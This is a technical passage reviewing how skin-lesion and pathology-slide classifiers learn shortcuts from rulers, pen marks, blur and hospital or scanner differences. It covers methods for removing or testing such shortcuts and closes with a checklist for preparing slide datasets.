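
These lesions were also very easy to classify. The AUC on the plain images was already 0.999 before unlearning, so these images reveal little about whether unlearning makes a network better or worse at diagnosis. Unlearning rulers had mixed effects when networks trained on the original ISIC data were tested on harder images from other sources. TABE raised the AUC from 0.744 to 0.846 on a set of 100 clinical photographs, but lowered it from 0.768 to 0.679 on photographs from a Korean hospital.

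### Whether seven marker heads were too many

Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei suggest that the earlier attempt may have failed because some of its seven heads interfered with each other. As evidence, they report that adding a second head sometimes made a network worse. Bissoto and colleagues had used LNTL, so the LNTL networks are the fairest test of this. These are their AUCs, averaged here over five outside test sets:

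| LNTL marker heads | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.760 |
| Camera | 0.744 |
| Ink | 0.697 |
| Rulers | 0.749 |
| Camera and ink | 0.745 |
| Camera and rulers | 0.738 |

The pairs did about as well as the single heads. One pair that mixed two methods, LNTL for the camera and CLGR for ink, fell to 0.625, so heads can interfere badly with each other. Every pair included a camera head, so the researchers never combined heads for two artefacts, let alone seven.

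LNTL itself is the more likely cause, since every LNTL network in the table did worse on average than the untreated one. GroupDRO handled the same seven artefacts at once and still raised the AUC on its trap test by 0.10, so the number of artefacts can't be the whole problem. The type of test probably matters too, because pasting a ruler beside an easy lesion changes one thing, whereas a trap set reverses several artefacts at once and includes harder lesions. Settling the question would require rerunning the seven-head network on the trap set, removing one head at a time, and then repeating this with CLGR.

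Another result raises doubts about whether unlearning helps by removing the targeted bias. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2022), in *Detecting Melanoma Fairly*, used TABE to unlearn skin tone with the same kind of network and the same ISIC images. On the 100 clinical photographs, the AUC rose from 0.744 to 0.859. Unlearning rulers had raised it to 0.846, and ink to 0.851. The set includes only 20 cancers, so each figure is uncertain, but the clinical photographs in the Atlas show the same pattern. If three unrelated targets bring similar gains, the extra head may be improving the network in some general way. A marker head trained on shuffled labels would be a good control, because it can't remove any particular bias. The researchers call for a check that the gains come from removing the targeted bias, and warn against treating such methods as "silver bullet solutions".

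### Penalising explanations

A developer who knows where the marker is in each image can be more direct and penalise the network for using those pixels. Rieger and colleagues call their version contextual decomposition explanation penalisation (CDEP). It splits the network's score for an image into two parts,

score = β + γ

where β is the contribution of a chosen group of pixels and γ is everything else. To calculate them, the program carries both parts separately through every layer. Training then minimises

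diagnosis loss + λ × sum of |β − target|

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and the developer chooses the target. For a marker the target is zero.

They tested this on 21,654 ISIC images with the same kind of coloured patches that Nauta and colleagues studied. They found the patches automatically by looking for areas whose colour was far from that of light skin.

| Training | AUC, test images without patches | AUC, all test images |
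|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Ordinary, images with patches left out | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Penalty on gradients | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.94 |

CDEP performed slightly better than leaving out the images with patches, and it kept all the data. The gradient penalty, an older method, reduces the derivative of the output with respect to each marked pixel. It performed badly, perhaps because such derivatives can miss a large marker, as they do in gradient maps. The comparison is a little unfair because the gradient penalty needs so much memory that the researchers had to train with small batches and could not search widely for good settings.

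The table also can't show whether CDEP would stop a patch from hiding a cancer, which is the dangerous case, because no malignant image in the collection has a patch. Testing CDEP with Nauta and colleagues' pasted patches would answer that. Wegley and colleagues' masks supply the ruler outlines that a penalty like CDEP's requires.

### Adding and removing markers at random

Augmentation means training on altered copies of the images, like the rotated and flipped ones in the Stanford study. Developers can alter markers in the same way, but the choice of alteration matters more than it might seem. For the invented clinic, this table shows how different kinds of augmentation change the factors by which a ruler, or its absence, multiplies the odds of cancer:

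| Training images | Factor with a ruler | Factor without |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 0.47 |
| Original, plus a ruler-free copy of each | 4 | 0.76 |
| Rulers pasted onto half of the unmarked images | 1.4 | 0.47 |
| Each lesion once with a ruler and once without | 1 | 1 |

Adding ruler-free copies does not reduce false alarms, because an image with a ruler is still four times as likely to come from the malignant class. Pasting rulers at random mostly corrects the false alarms but does not correct the missed cancers. Showing the classifier every lesion with and without a ruler corrects both errors. It also removes the link between rulers and the lesion's appearance, which avoids the reversed shortcut that reweighting can create.

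The developer should erase the real rulers and paste new ones onto every lesion. Otherwise, real rulers would still appear with cancers and pasted ones with moles, and the network could use the difference. Erased areas should also be equally common in both diagnoses. This work accustoms the network to rulers. By contrast, Nauta and colleagues retrained a network on images without patches, and pasted patches still misled it.

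Attia and Mukherjee's method, CAMEO, alters the background instead. It uses heat maps to estimate where the lesion is, keeps that area and repaints the rest as textured skin of another tone. They trained a network on 774 melanomas and 774 other lesions from HAM10000, with repainted copies of both. To test it, they placed 150 lesions on backgrounds of six skin tones. The diagnosis changed in 5.4% of these cases, compared with 19.8% for a network trained without the copies.

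Random backgrounds that didn't resemble skin worked as well as skin tones, with accuracies of 81.6% and 81.0% respectively on a test set with swapped backgrounds. In an earlier version of CAMEO, filling the background with one flat colour gave only 56.4%, apparently because the colour became a new shortcut. A network trained with gradient reversal to ignore the brightness of the image's edges reached 73.4%.

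CAMEO is weak evidence about rulers, because Attia and Mukherjee tested only changes of skin tone. Repainting removes a ruler from the copy but leaves it in the original (second row of the table above), so a ruler could still raise the score. The swapped test images were also made with the same masks and kind of editing as the training copies, which may have favoured CAMEO. On 63 real photographs of darker skin that resembled the training data, its AUC was 0.676, compared with 0.796 when trained without the copies.

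### Judging a retrained classifier

A successful remedy may lower the score on an ordinary test, where the shortcut still works. GroupDRO lowered the AUC when the trap was weak. CAMEO's accuracy on ordinary images was 83.6%, against 84.8% without the copies, although a difference that small could be chance. A developer who keeps whichever version scores highest on held-out images from the same clinics will tend to keep the shortcut. But a lower score doesn't show that a remedy worked, because damaging the network also lowers the score.

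Paired images of the same lesion with and without a ruler come closest to measuring the effect that the developer wants to remove. Adding a ruler should change the diagnosis no more often than photographing the same lesion twice does, and the changes should go about equally in both directions. The test should use ruler designs that were not in the training images. A network that gives every lesion the same score would pass this test, so the network also has to separate melanomas from nevi on unmarked images. Those images need to be hard enough to reveal a drop in performance, which the Heidelberg lesions were not.

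Trap sets test the effect of real markers in real photographs, but a network that overcorrects can score well on them. If reweighting makes a network treat rulers as a sign that a lesion is benign, it will do well on a trap test in which most rulers are beside benign lesions. The paired test would reveal this, because adding a ruler would lower the malignancy scores. Developers also have to choose their settings without looking at the trap test. When researchers testing GroupDRO used information from the test to choose the settings, the AUC reached 0.77, but developers could not count on that result in practice.

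Every comparison needs an untreated network of the same design, trained for just as long, with several runs of each. A planted artefact, such as the artificial lens that Rane and colleagues used, provides an even better reference, because a developer can also train a network on the same images without the artefact. She can then apply the remedy to the network that learned the shortcut and see how closely it matches the one trained on the clean images.

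Testing on images from other clinics shows whether the remedy works on markers it was not designed for. In *Artifact-Based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models*, GroupDRO improved the results on PH2, where many pictures have dark corners like those in the training images. It did not improve the results on the dermoscopic images from the Atlas, which have rulers of a different style. The researchers concluded that their networks had learned to ignore the artefacts seen in training, but not to rely more on the lesion in general. A clinic that buys a new brand of ruler should therefore repeat the paired test with it, even if the classifier passed with the old one.

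## Pen marks, scanners and hospitals in pathology slides

Some pathologists draw on the glass slide in felt pen when they read it under a microscope, often around a tumour. If nobody wipes the slide before scanning it, the ink appears in the digital image. The ink can give a classifier a stronger clue than a ruler does, because a pathologist who circles a tumour has usually diagnosed it rather than only suspected it.

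### How one slide becomes thousands of training examples

To make a slide, laboratory staff preserve a piece of tissue in formalin, set it in wax, cut a very thin slice and stain it. The usual stains are haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. A scanner then photographs the slide to produce a whole-slide image, in which each pixel is about 0.25 or 0.5 micrometres wide.

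Pathology slide images are very large. Those used by Yacob, Siarov and colleagues (2023) in *Weakly supervised detection and classification of basal cell carcinoma using graph-transformer* measured between about 71,000 and 207,000 pixels and took up as much as 5.3 GB each. An ordinary network can't process an image this large at once, so they cut each one into tiles of 224 by 224 pixels at a lower magnification and kept the tiles that were at least 15% tissue. This left between 22 and 14,710 tiles per slide, and 5.2 million tiles for training.

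The label usually applies to the whole slide, because outlining every tumour by hand takes pathologists too long. In a made-up example, a developer has 100 malignant and 100 benign slides, each with 5,000 tiles. On each malignant slide, 200 tiles show tumour and another 50 contain ink. The crudest approach is to copy the slide's label onto all its tiles. Tiles of healthy tissue are then labelled "malignant" about half the time, so the network learns very little from them. Tiles with tumour or ink always have that label, and green ink is much easier to recognise than a tumour.

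Many systems instead use multiple-instance learning. This assumes only that a malignant slide has at least one malignant tile and a benign slide has none, which is as true of the ink in this example as of the tumour. A common version calculates

slide score = sum over all tiles of (attention × tile score)

where the attention weights add up to 1 and the network learns how to assign them. If it gives each of the 50 inked tiles 100 times as much attention as any other tile, they receive half of the total, although they make up only 1% of the slide. A small mark can therefore decide the diagnosis.

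### When a pen mark gives away the diagnosis

Lucassen, Blokx and Veta (2024), in *Tissue Cross-Section and Pen Marking Segmentation in Whole Slide Images*, note that most pen marks are close to tissue that matters for the diagnosis, whereas dust and air bubbles land in random places. *SliDL*, a paper on a slide-processing toolbox, warns that a network may just learn to recognise the ink and then be useless in a clinic where nobody has marked the slides.

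Pen marks can be almost perfectly associated with cancer. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment* (Mulliqi, Blilie and colleagues, 2025) describes the protocol for a large study of prostate biopsies. In the study's largest cohort, from the Swedish screening trial STHLM3, the marking was so consistent that the protocol excludes any slide on which the ink and the diagnosis disagree. Among the remaining slides, pen marks appear on all the cancerous biopsies and none of the benign ones. If the marks stayed visible, a program that detected only ink would have an AUC of 1 on this cohort.

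Mulliqi and colleagues point out that a pen mark can also throw the scanner out of focus, so a network could learn to associate blur with cancer. Covering up the ink would not remove the blur.

Ink is most common in old archives. According to *Ink Marker Segmentation in Histopathology Images Using Deep Learning* (2020), ink affects about 12% of the slides in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), one of the largest public collections. *Automated quality assessment of large digitised histology cohorts by artificial intelligence* describes ink as unlikely to be a problem in laboratories that routinely diagnose from digital images, presumably because pathologists there can annotate the image instead of the glass. A network that learned from archive slides to associate ink with cancer would not have that clue in such a laboratory and might miss cancers.

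### Marks on every slide and marks on one kind of tumour

A classifier cannot use the presence of a pen mark to detect tumour if every slide has one. Before scanning, staff at Yacob and colleagues' hospital in Gothenburg wrote the letter B and up to three digits on each slide to show which slides came from the same tumour. Some of these marks were as large as the tissue. About 40% of the 1,832 slides showed only healthy skin, mostly from excisions that had tumour on other slides, and these healthy slides were marked in the same way.

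The handwriting could have been a clue if slides from one tumour had appeared in both the training and test sets. Yacob and colleagues prevented this by splitting the data by patient. They also write that no ink entered the training tiles because the program that cut up the slides did not recognise the marks as tissue, but they report no check of this. A tile needed only 15% tissue, so a mark close to the skin could still have shared a tile with it. Any ink that did get through would have been about as common beside healthy skin as beside tumours, so the classifier's 93.5% accuracy at detecting tumours is unlikely to depend much on pen marks.

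The marks were more of a problem in Hellmann, Anokhin and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation artificial intelligence models enable high-accuracy diagnostic differentiation of hybrid neurofibroma/schwannoma*. They used 115 tumours to train networks to distinguish two benign nerve-sheath tumours, neurofibroma and schwannoma, from hybrids of the two. They had not cropped the hybrid slides closely enough, so pen marks remained on them. Schwannoma samples tended to be small, so a high proportion of their tiles contained background and staircase-like artefacts. The networks could therefore use these features, as well as the tissue, to tell the tumours apart.

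The best networks achieved an average AUC of 1.00 in cross-validation, where these clues would have helped them. To test the networks on other scanners, Hellmann and colleagues set aside 17 hybrid slides, which had different artefacts, including blur and scanning defects. One network recognised 96% of them, but the test set contained no other tumours, so a network that called every slide a hybrid would have scored 100%. The 96% is also the best result among more than 100 versions tested on these few slides, so luck probably contributed.

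Another classifier, the best of its type in cross-validation, recognised only about 39% of the test hybrids. It had been trained to tell tiles of the two pure tumours apart, without hybrids as a class, so it can hardly have failed because it learned that ink means "hybrid". Differences in scanning or staining are a more likely cause. Hellmann and colleagues blame mismatched artefacts for much of the lost performance, but they don't measure how much any network relied on ink.

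### The missing ink experiment

A pathology version of the Heidelberg ink study, comparing scans of the same slides with and without pen marks, may exist but is hard to find. *How to learn with intentional mistakes* describes a stress test of a prostate cancer algorithm in which every artefact that researchers added could impair the algorithm if it was severe enough. This appears to be the test reported in *Quality control stress test for deep learning-based diagnostic model in digital pathology* (Schömig-Markiefka, Pryalukhin and colleagues, 2021). However, a general loss of accuracy doesn't show whether an artefact pushes slides towards a diagnosis of cancer, as a learned shortcut would.

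Sun, van Midden and colleagues (2025), in *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification*, looked for such shortcuts inside a classifier. Their method takes five steps:

1. Convert each tile into 512 numbers with CONCH, a network already trained on pathology images.
2. Train a second network to rewrite these as a longer list of 2,048 numbers, called concepts, nearly all of which are zero for any one tile.
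3. Show a pathologist the ten tiles that score highest on each concept, so that she can name it.
4. Train a classifier that adds up the concepts with fixed weights, which makes each concept's contribution to the diagnosis easy to calculate.
5. Set the unwanted concepts to zero and train the classifier again.

Only 74 concepts were ever active. In a classifier for prostate cancer, three of the ten concepts that contributed most represented blurred areas or tissue borders and had no diagnostic value. After Sun and colleagues removed these and the other artefact concepts, accuracy stayed at 91.6% and the AUC fell from 0.970 to 0.964. The classifier evidently did not need them to do well on slides from the same collection. The result does not show how many of its original diagnoses had depended on them, or whether removing them would help at another hospital.

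The blur may have come partly from ink. The prostate slides were from a public competition called PANDA, which drew its slides from two sources. Mulliqi and colleagues exclude slides from one of these sources if there is ink on the tissue, because of what PANDA's participants had found. But blur has many other causes, and Sun and colleagues did not investigate whether ink contributed.

The prostate protocol could provide the missing experiment. For two cohorts, the researchers wash slides that have ink on the tissue and scan them again. They keep only the latest scan from each scanner, but any first scans that still exist could be paired with the new ones to show the same tissue with and without real ink. Running a classifier on both scans and counting the changed diagnoses in each direction would measure the combined effect of the ink and the blur it causes. Most of these slides will show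 cancer, so the experiment would mainly reveal cancers that the classifier misses without the ink. Measuring false alarms would require drawing on benign slides too.

### Finding and masking ink

Most programs for analysing slides begin by separating tissue from background, which also removes any ink well away from the tissue. Traditional methods do this with brightness or colour thresholds, but Lucassen and colleagues warn that they often leave artefacts behind and need manual adjustment for unusual slides.

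Lucassen and colleagues instead trained a network to outline tissue and pen marks separately, using 200 slides of pigmented skin lesions. To give it more examples, they copied pen marks from the training slides and pasted altered versions at random positions. They measured its accuracy with the Dice score:

Dice = 2 × area shared by the predicted and true outlines ÷ (predicted area + true area)

The average for pen marks was 0.912. If the two outlines are the same size, the network missed about 9% of the ink. Only eight of the test slides had pen marks, so the true average could be quite different. The network falsely detected ink on eight of the 32 slides without pen marks. Five of these detections covered only about 100 pixels, whereas every real mark covered more than 10,000, so a minimum size would remove them. The other three were clear mistakes, caused by a large dust particle, a printed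 symbol and a thick layer of skin.

*Ink Marker Segmentation in Histopathology Images Using Deep Learning* reports an F1 score of 94.53% for its best network, using data from 79 slides. F1 is the same as the Dice score when both are calculated over pixels.

General quality-control tools look for ink along with other defects. HistoQC, a free program from 2019, uses hand-designed features. *Digital pathology*, a review of the field, describes HistoQC's first version as more of a prototype and complex to configure. *GrandQC* (Weng, Seper and colleagues, 2024) describes a newer program of the same name that uses two deep-learning networks, one to find the tissue and another to label pen marks, folds, blur, air bubbles and other defects within it. The Dice score was 0.957 for finding tissue and between 0.919 and 0.938 for finding tissue free of artefacts, depending on the magnification. These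 scores don't measure how much ink the program misses. Weng and colleagues call the accuracy of older tools such as HistoQC moderate, but they are promoting a competing program.

GrandQC can also flag parts of a tumour as artefacts. During development, it labelled the dark pigment in melanomas as air bubbles. Weng and colleagues added pigmented melanomas to the training slides, but the program can still make this error with very dark tumours. Deleting everything it flags could therefore remove the cancer from a slide that is still labelled "malignant". The program reports each type of artefact separately, so a developer working with melanomas can ignore the air-bubble category and still remove ink.

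Discarding whole slides is rarely practical. *GrandQC adaptation as an artificial intelligence tool for quantitative artifact detection* reports that 97.1% of the slides in one laboratory had at least one pixel that the program classified as an artefact, but the median share of the tissue affected was only 1.46%.

When the ink lies over the tumour, removing inked tiles discards those most useful to the network. It can also leave a trace if the network uses information about where the tiles were. Ordinary multiple-instance learning does not, but Yacob and colleagues' classifier linked each tile to as many as eight neighbours. In a system like theirs, a ring of missing tiles could reveal the tumour almost as well as the pen did.

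### Painting ink out or washing it off

Translucent ink leaves some of the tissue visible, so a program can try to restore it. *Restoration of marker occluded hematoxylin and eosin stained whole slide histology images* (2019) does this with a generative adversarial network, which trains one network to produce clean tiles and another to tell them from real ones. A separate classifier classified more than 96% of the corrected tiles as clean tissue. In another check, 40% of genuinely clean images were mistaken for corrected ones, which suggests that real and restored tissue were hard to tell apart.

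A corrected tile may look convincing and still be wrong. The correlation between edges in the images before and after correction averaged 0.61 for tiles with opaque ink, compared with at least 0.83 for the other types. Where the ink hid everything, the program filled the space with random texture. On five whole slides, removing the ink also "revived" between 5,400 and 94,668 cell nuclei per slide. Many of these were presumably real nuclei showing through the ink, but a pathologist would not want to count any that the program had created.

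*Artifact Removal in Histopathology Images* (2022) identifies a problem with CycleGAN, a popular method that trains one network to remove the artefact and a second to put it back. Training rewards the pair for recovering the original image, but many marked images have the same clean version. If the first network completely removes a blue ring or a green line from the same tissue, the second cannot determine which to restore. It could do so only if the first left a hidden trace of the mark in the "clean" image, and a cancer classifier might learn to use that trace.

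The glass slide is often still in the archive, so a pathology laboratory can wash off the ink and scan it again, which dermatologists working from old photographs can't do. This recovers the real tissue and usually the focus as well. It takes staff time, and developers who download public images can't do it. Mulliqi and colleagues mask the background on every slide, which removes ink beside the tissue. Where they control the scanning, they also wash and rescan slides that have ink on the tissue or focus problems. They exclude a slide if neither method is possible.

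### Stain, scanner and hospital

Cleaning the glass does not remove the differences between laboratories' slides. One laboratory may use a stronger stain or cut thicker slices than another, and scanners reproduce colour differently. *Open-source framework for detecting bias and overfitting for large pathology images* (Sildnes, Shvetsov and colleagues, 2026) shows a slide on which scanner stripes and air bubbles become visible only after strong contrast enhancement. A network can detect such flaws even when a pathologist would not notice them.

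These differences predict the diagnosis when hospitals treat different mixes of patients. According to Sildnes and colleagues, Howard and colleagues showed in 2021 that some hospitals in TCGA had a higher proportion of patients with severe cancers, and that networks could identify the hospital and use it as a shortcut. Adjusting or randomly varying the colours did not prevent this. In the breast-cancer slides, false positives were much more common at one hospital where most of the patients had African ancestry. Dehkharghanian and colleagues (2023), also summarised by Sildnes and colleagues, used 8,579 TCGA slides and could match a tile to its hospital with about 80% accuracy.

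Developers can test for this shortcut by putting all of a hospital's slides in either the training data or the test data. In the earlier example of two pooled clinics, identifying the clinic gave an AUC of about 0.75 overall but only 0.5 within either clinic. A network that relies on recognising hospitals will therefore do worse at one it has never seen. The network can still learn the shortcut from the training hospitals, so splitting the data this way reveals the problem without removing it.

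The method also requires each held-out hospital to have patients with every diagnosis. Hellmann and colleagues could not balance their centres because the hybrid tumours are rare and mostly go to expert hospitals. When they held out one centre, the test set contained only hybrids.

### What pathology foundation models encode

Many recent classifiers are built on a foundation model, a large network that learns general features from millions of unlabelled tiles. A developer then trains a small classifier on those features. If the features contain information about the hospital, every classifier built on them can use it.

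Sildnes and colleagues compared Phikon-v2, a foundation model with 307 million parameters trained on 460 million tiles, including tiles from TCGA, with a much smaller network that they trained only on lung-cancer slides from TCGA. For each model, they tested how well a linear probe, the simple detector described earlier, could identify which of five hospitals a tile came from. They balanced tumour stages across the hospitals so that differences in the patients' disease would not reveal the hospital. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

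| Share of training tiles given to the probe | Phikon-v2 | Smaller network |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 61.1% | 35.6% |
| 25% | 53.4% | 31.0% |
| 5% | 42.9% | 29.3% |

The slides all came from the same make of scanner, so differences between brands can't explain the result. Sildnes and colleagues give a 95% interval of 61.0% to 61.2% for the top left figure, which is far too narrow. Even if all of the about 10,600 test tiles were independent, the interval should extend almost a percentage point in each direction, and tiles from the same patient are not independent. Still, the gap between the two models is much too large for sampling error of that size to explain.

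Sildnes and colleagues suggest two reasons why the larger model might encode more about the hospital, though they tested neither. It has more capacity for fine detail, and it learns from more varied batches of tiles. A network that learns by comparing tiles can distinguish two from different hospitals by their stain, but it has to use the tissue if both come from the same hospital. Two tiles from the same hospital appear together in a batch less often when the collection is larger.

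Kömen and colleagues (2024) also found that all nine foundation models they compared encoded which hospital a tile came from, in a comparison that Sildnes and colleagues partly repeated. For Phikon-v2, the probe identified the hospital with 90% accuracy on the original lung tiles and 70% after colour normalisation, which adjusts every tile to match the colours of a reference image, so colour was only part of the clue. De Jong and colleagues (2025) found that most of the ten public models they examined grouped tiles more by hospital than by biological type.

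These tests show that features still contain information about the hospital even after training on a huge and varied collection. They don't measure how often the hospital causes a wrong diagnosis, and Sildnes and colleagues acknowledge that a probe can do well on a model that is not biased.

The framework of Sildnes and colleagues is free and can repeat the probe during a model's training, using an ordinary computer with a good graphics card. Training the probe took them about 30 seconds once the features were ready. The framework also draws maps that place similar tiles close together, which a developer can colour by hospital. These maps can disagree with the numerical scores for separation. Phikon-v2's tiles visibly separated by hospital, but the scores were close to zero because each hospital's tiles formed several small clusters instead of one.

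The same framework could test for ink. Weng and colleagues have published GrandQC's artefact masks for all the TCGA slides, so a developer could label tiles as inked or clean without drawing outlines. The developer would still need a paired test to find out whether the classifier uses the ink.

### Precautions in the prostate protocol

Mulliqi and colleagues published their plans before reporting results, which makes it harder to change the analysis to suit the findings. They treat the patient, the laboratory and the scanner as separate sources of leakage. They keep all slides from one patient together and use slides without a patient identifier only for development. A test cohort counts as fully external only if neither its laboratory nor its scanner supplied any development data. One Polish cohort was scanned on two machines, one of which had also scanned development slides, so they will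 use only the images from the other machine.

During training, they will sample slides so that the laboratory and scanner no longer predict the diagnosis. This has the same aim as reweighting images with and without rulers. They will then freeze the system, including its thresholds, before running it on the validation cohorts.

They also have a paired test for scanners. Five scanners digitised the same 287 slides, and two digitised another 503. They plan to report, for each pair of scanners, how often the system gives different results for the same slide.

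Hospitals can also differ in how they grade tumours, so a disagreement with the local pathologist may look like a failure of the program. To separate the two, one experienced pathologist will regrade a sample of slides from many of the cohorts. These are good precautions, but they are still plans, and the protocol contains no measurement of how well they work.

### A checklist for a slide dataset

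1. Ask each laboratory who writes on its slides, at what stage and for what reason. Record the hospital, the individual scanner and the scanning date for every slide.
2. Run an ink detector on all the slides, including the areas outside the tissue. Check a sample by eye, with extra slides from any heavily pigmented tumours.
3. Tabulate ink, blur, hospital and scanner against the diagnosis, then repeat the tables for ink and blur within each hospital.
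4. Wash and rescan slides that have ink on the tissue, if the glass is available. Keep the original scans for testing.
5. Mask the background and any remaining ink. Exclude slides on which the ink hides the tumour, and look through a sample of the finished tiles for coloured edges.
6. Keep all of a patient's slides together. Then hold out whole hospitals and scanners for testing, choosing hospitals that have both benign and malignant cases.
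7. Sample or weight the training slides so that the hospital and scanner do not predict the diagnosis.
8. Train probes to detect the hospital and ink from the network's features. If they succeed, compare the results with another foundation model or with colour-normalised tiles.
9. Freeze the classifier and its threshold. Report sensitivity, specificity and AUC separately for each held-out hospital.
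10. Run the classifier on the same slides before and after washing, and on scans of the same slides from different machines. Count the diagnoses that change in each direction.
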